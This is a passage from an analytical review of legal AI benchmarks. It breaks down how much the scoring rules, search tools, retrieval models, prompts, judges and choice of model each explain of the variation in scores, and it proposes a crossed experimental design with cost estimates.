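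The remaining 683 comes from interactions, where one factor's effect depends on another. For example, some models gain more from tools than others. The parts add up to the total, apart from rounding, because every model appears once in every combination. The table also gives the same breakdown for the 26 all-pass scores alone.

| Factor | Sum of squares, all 52 scores | Share | Sum of squares, all-pass only | Share |
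|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | 32,555 | 77.2% | – | – |
| Tools | 7,510 | 17.8% | 3,288 | 73.6% |
| Model | 1,406 | 3.3% | 764 | 17.1% |
| Interactions | 683 | 1.6% | 417 | 9.3% |
| Total | 42,153 | 100% | 4,470 | 100% |

The scoring rule accounts for more than three quarters of the variation, although it doesn't change the answers. The choice among 13 models accounts for about 3%, even though most leaderboards are meant to compare models. Under all-pass scoring, tools matter about four times as much as the choice of model.

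The factors rank in the same order when the 52 scores are converted from percentages to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. On this scale, a rise from 5% to 15% is a bigger change than one from 50% to 60%, as it arguably should be. The scoring rule then explains 69% of the spread, tools 24%, the model 4% and interactions 3%.

Little of the spread attributed to the choice of model is noise. With tools, the models' all-pass scores have a standard deviation of 9.7 points, and each score has a standard error of about two points. But only two of the 12 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard differ significantly, so the ranking separates groups of models better than individual models.

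### The shares depend on what a study varies

Scoring's 77% share of the spread depends on what Drozdov and colleagues chose to compare, so it can't be applied to published legal scores in general. They compared a very strict scoring rule with a lenient one, and a full set of search tools with none, but their 13 models were all strong and all released between February and June 2026. Including a weak model from 2023 would have raised the share explained by the choice of model. With only the three highest-scoring models, that choice would have explained 0.6% of the all-pass variation instead of 17%. The study held language, legal training, prompt wording and the choice of judge fixed, so the decomposition can't measure their effects.

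Other studies give very different shares. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) tested every combination of three retrieval models and two language models on 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. The retrieval model selects which of 4,876 passages the language model reads. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 95%, 77% and 75% of the questions correctly, depending on the retrieval model, and GPT-5.2 answered 93%, 76% and 73%. By the same arithmetic as above, the retrieval model accounts for 99% of the variation in these six scores and the language model for less than 1%.

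For groundedness (whether the retrieved passages support the answer), the retrieval model's share of the spread falls to 47%. The language model accounts for 28%, and the interaction between the two accounts for the remaining quarter. GPT-5.2's answers were 9 to 10 points less grounded than Gemini's with the two weaker retrieval models, but not with the best one. A statistical test in the study detected this interaction for groundedness but not for correctness.

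Butler and Butler disclose that they founded Isaacus, which makes the winning retrieval model and sponsored the benchmark. They worded the questions to share as few words as possible with the relevant passages, which makes retrieval harder and probably increases how much of the spread it explains. They also chose two language models of similar strength, so the 1% doesn't show that the language model is unimportant in general.

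*LegalScope* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite pattern. It tested 28 models on 861 exam questions and on 276 prompts based on real Chinese judgments, in which the model had to argue for or against the court's view. Scores on the cases ranged from 31.6 out of 100 for LLaMA 3.1 8B to 92.8 for a version of GPT-5.5. Differences between models account for 90% of the variation in the 56 automatic scores, the difference between exams and cases for less than 0.1%, and the interaction between model and task type for 10%.

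The task explains only a tiny share of the variation, partly because of the rubric. Han and colleagues revised the rubric for the case answers twice. On the same 200 answers, the automatic grader gave an average of 76.8 with the first version, 56.3 with a stricter one and 71.3 with the final one, while a lawyer's average was 75.5. If they had kept the strict version and every model's case score had been 15 points lower, the difference between exams and cases would account for about a third of the variation.

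A single failed run can also distort each factor's share of the spread, as Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 5.4% does in *LAMUS*. The table breaks down the scores of the study's six models under three kinds of prompt.

| Share of variation in *LAMUS* | With Gemini | Without Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 83% | 58% |
| Prompt | 7% | 21% |
| Interaction | 10% | 21% |

Anyone who decomposed the published scores without noticing the failure would conclude that prompts hardly matter. How much of the spread prompts explain probably also depends on the model generation. Purushothama and colleagues cite later work in which GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to prompt changes.

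### Effect sizes side by side

Shares from different studies can't be combined, but the table shows how many points each change moved the score, using comparisons from this section and earlier ones. Scores on a 0-to-1 scale are multiplied by 100.

| Factor | Change | Points | Metric | What else differed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Weighted pass to all-pass, 13 models with tools | −51.6 | Both | Nothing | Drozdov and colleagues |
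| Scoring | Exact to fuzzy matching, SaulLM | +45.6 | Precision | Nothing | El Hamdani and colleagues |
| Scoring | First to strict rubric, 200 answers | −20.5 | Rubric score | Nothing reported | Han and colleagues |
| Task | 4 to 32 answer options, Gemini 2.5 Pro | −33.0 | Accuracy | Chance level | Fan and colleagues |
| Input | Search tools added, 13 models | +22.5 | All-pass | Number of steps allowed | Drozdov and colleagues |
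| Input | Weakest to best retrieval model | +20.0 | Correct answers | Nothing | Butler and Butler |
| Input | Decisive facts removed, ten models | −16 | Weighted kappa | Nothing | Zhang and colleagues |
| Input | 200 revealing phrases removed | −1.4 | Macro-F1 | Nothing | Watson and colleagues |
| Law | Health to family law | −29.3 | All-pass | Questions | Drozdov and colleagues |
| Law | UK to Chinese exams, 28 models | −22.3 | Exam score | Questions, format, language | Han and colleagues |
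| Language | English to Thai, everyday sentences | −17 | Accuracy | Nothing except translation | Ioannou and colleagues |
| Prompt | More careful prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 | −25.0 | Accuracy | Nothing | *Confidently Wrong* |
| Prompt | The same careful prompt, GPT-5.4 | −1.5 | Accuracy | Nothing | *Confidently Wrong* |
| Prompt | Zero-shot to chain-of-thought, LLaMA-3-8B | +10.5 | Accuracy | Other parts of the prompt | *LAMUS* |
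| Training | Zero-shot to fine-tuned, LLaMA-3-8B | +19.9 | Accuracy | Possibly the prompt | *LAMUS* |
| Training | Fine-tuning for charge prediction | +18.4 | Accuracy | Nothing reported | Yang and colleagues |
| Training | Labour-law training, 12 tasks | +17 | Average task score | Nothing reported | Lan and colleagues |

Only rows from the same study and metric are directly comparable. In *LAMUS*, fine-tuning added about twice as many points as the chain-of-thought prompt. In Legal Research Bench, tools added 22.5 points to the average all-pass score, and the best model with tools scored 30.3 points above the worst. The 29.3-point gap between health and family law is about as large, but it comes from different questions, as does the gap between the two exam averages from *LegalScope*. Han and colleagues say that their comparisons don't isolate the effect of language or legal system.

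The table supports only rough conclusions across studies. Changing the scoring rule can move a score by 20 to 50 points even when the model's answers stay the same. The three training results range only from 17 to 20 points, but all three models were trained on tasks like those in their tests. Prompt effects vary the most, from 25 points to almost nothing for the same change. Most rows are in the table because someone found a large effect and reported it, so a typical change probably has a smaller effect.

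### An experiment that would settle the shares

To estimate all the shares together, researchers would need a crossed design, in which every question meets every combination of the other factors. A feasible version could use 300 questions, four open models, each before and after legal training, five prompt wordings, and answers with and without search tools, with three runs of everything:

$$300 \times 4 \times 2 \times 5 \times 2 \times 3 = 72{,}000 \text{ answers}$$

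The models with tools in Legal Research Bench cost $1.74 per question on average, so the half of the answers that use tools would cost around $63,000. Adding scoring rules would cost little, because researchers can apply each one to the same saved answers.

The models should range from weak to strong, and the prompts have to ask for the same thing. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on designs of this kind, points out that a paraphrase with an added criterion is a different test rather than a different prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds that the wordings should keep the same answer format and level of reasoning. Under that rule, chain-of-thought would be a separate factor.

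Having several wordings matters because extra questions can't make up for a single prompt. For one model with $n_i$ questions, $n_p$ wordings and $n_r$ runs, the squared standard error of the average score is roughly

$$SE^2 = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma_{ip}^2}{n_i n_p} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{n_i n_p n_r}$$

where the four variances come from the questions, the wordings, the combination of the two, and the repeated runs. If average scores under different wordings have a standard deviation of 4 points, a test with one wording has an uncertainty of at least 4 points, even with a million questions. Four wordings would reduce this part to 2 points.

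The choice of LLM judge can also explain much of the spread in scores. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), a study of general chatbot and mental-health benchmarks, differences in judges' leniency made up more than 94% of the variance in scores on one benchmark with a single judge. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), also outside law, had seven models rate the same texts. It attributes 33.4% of the variation to some models consistently scoring higher than others, and another 32.2% to models disagreeing about particular texts. A legal experiment should therefore use several judges and have lawyers grade a sample of the answers.

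In Legal Research Bench, about 40% of the variation in whether a single answer passes comes from the question and about 4% from the model. The other 56% comes from chance and from models being good at different questions. Drozdov and colleagues ran each model only once per question, so their data can't separate the two. Chance could be a large part of the 56%, since Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that models changed their answers to many hard legal questions even at temperature zero. Repeated runs would fill this gap, which is the largest in the existing data.

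The law itself is the hardest factor to include because the right answer changes with it. Researchers could use the same facts in each country, such as a tenant with a broken boiler, and have local lawyers write the reference answers and rubrics. The rubrics would still differ in length and difficulty, so a fair comparison would need many sets of facts and a second run with the relevant law in the prompt. Language is easier to separate because lawyers can translate the facts and the relevant law and keep the same reference answer.
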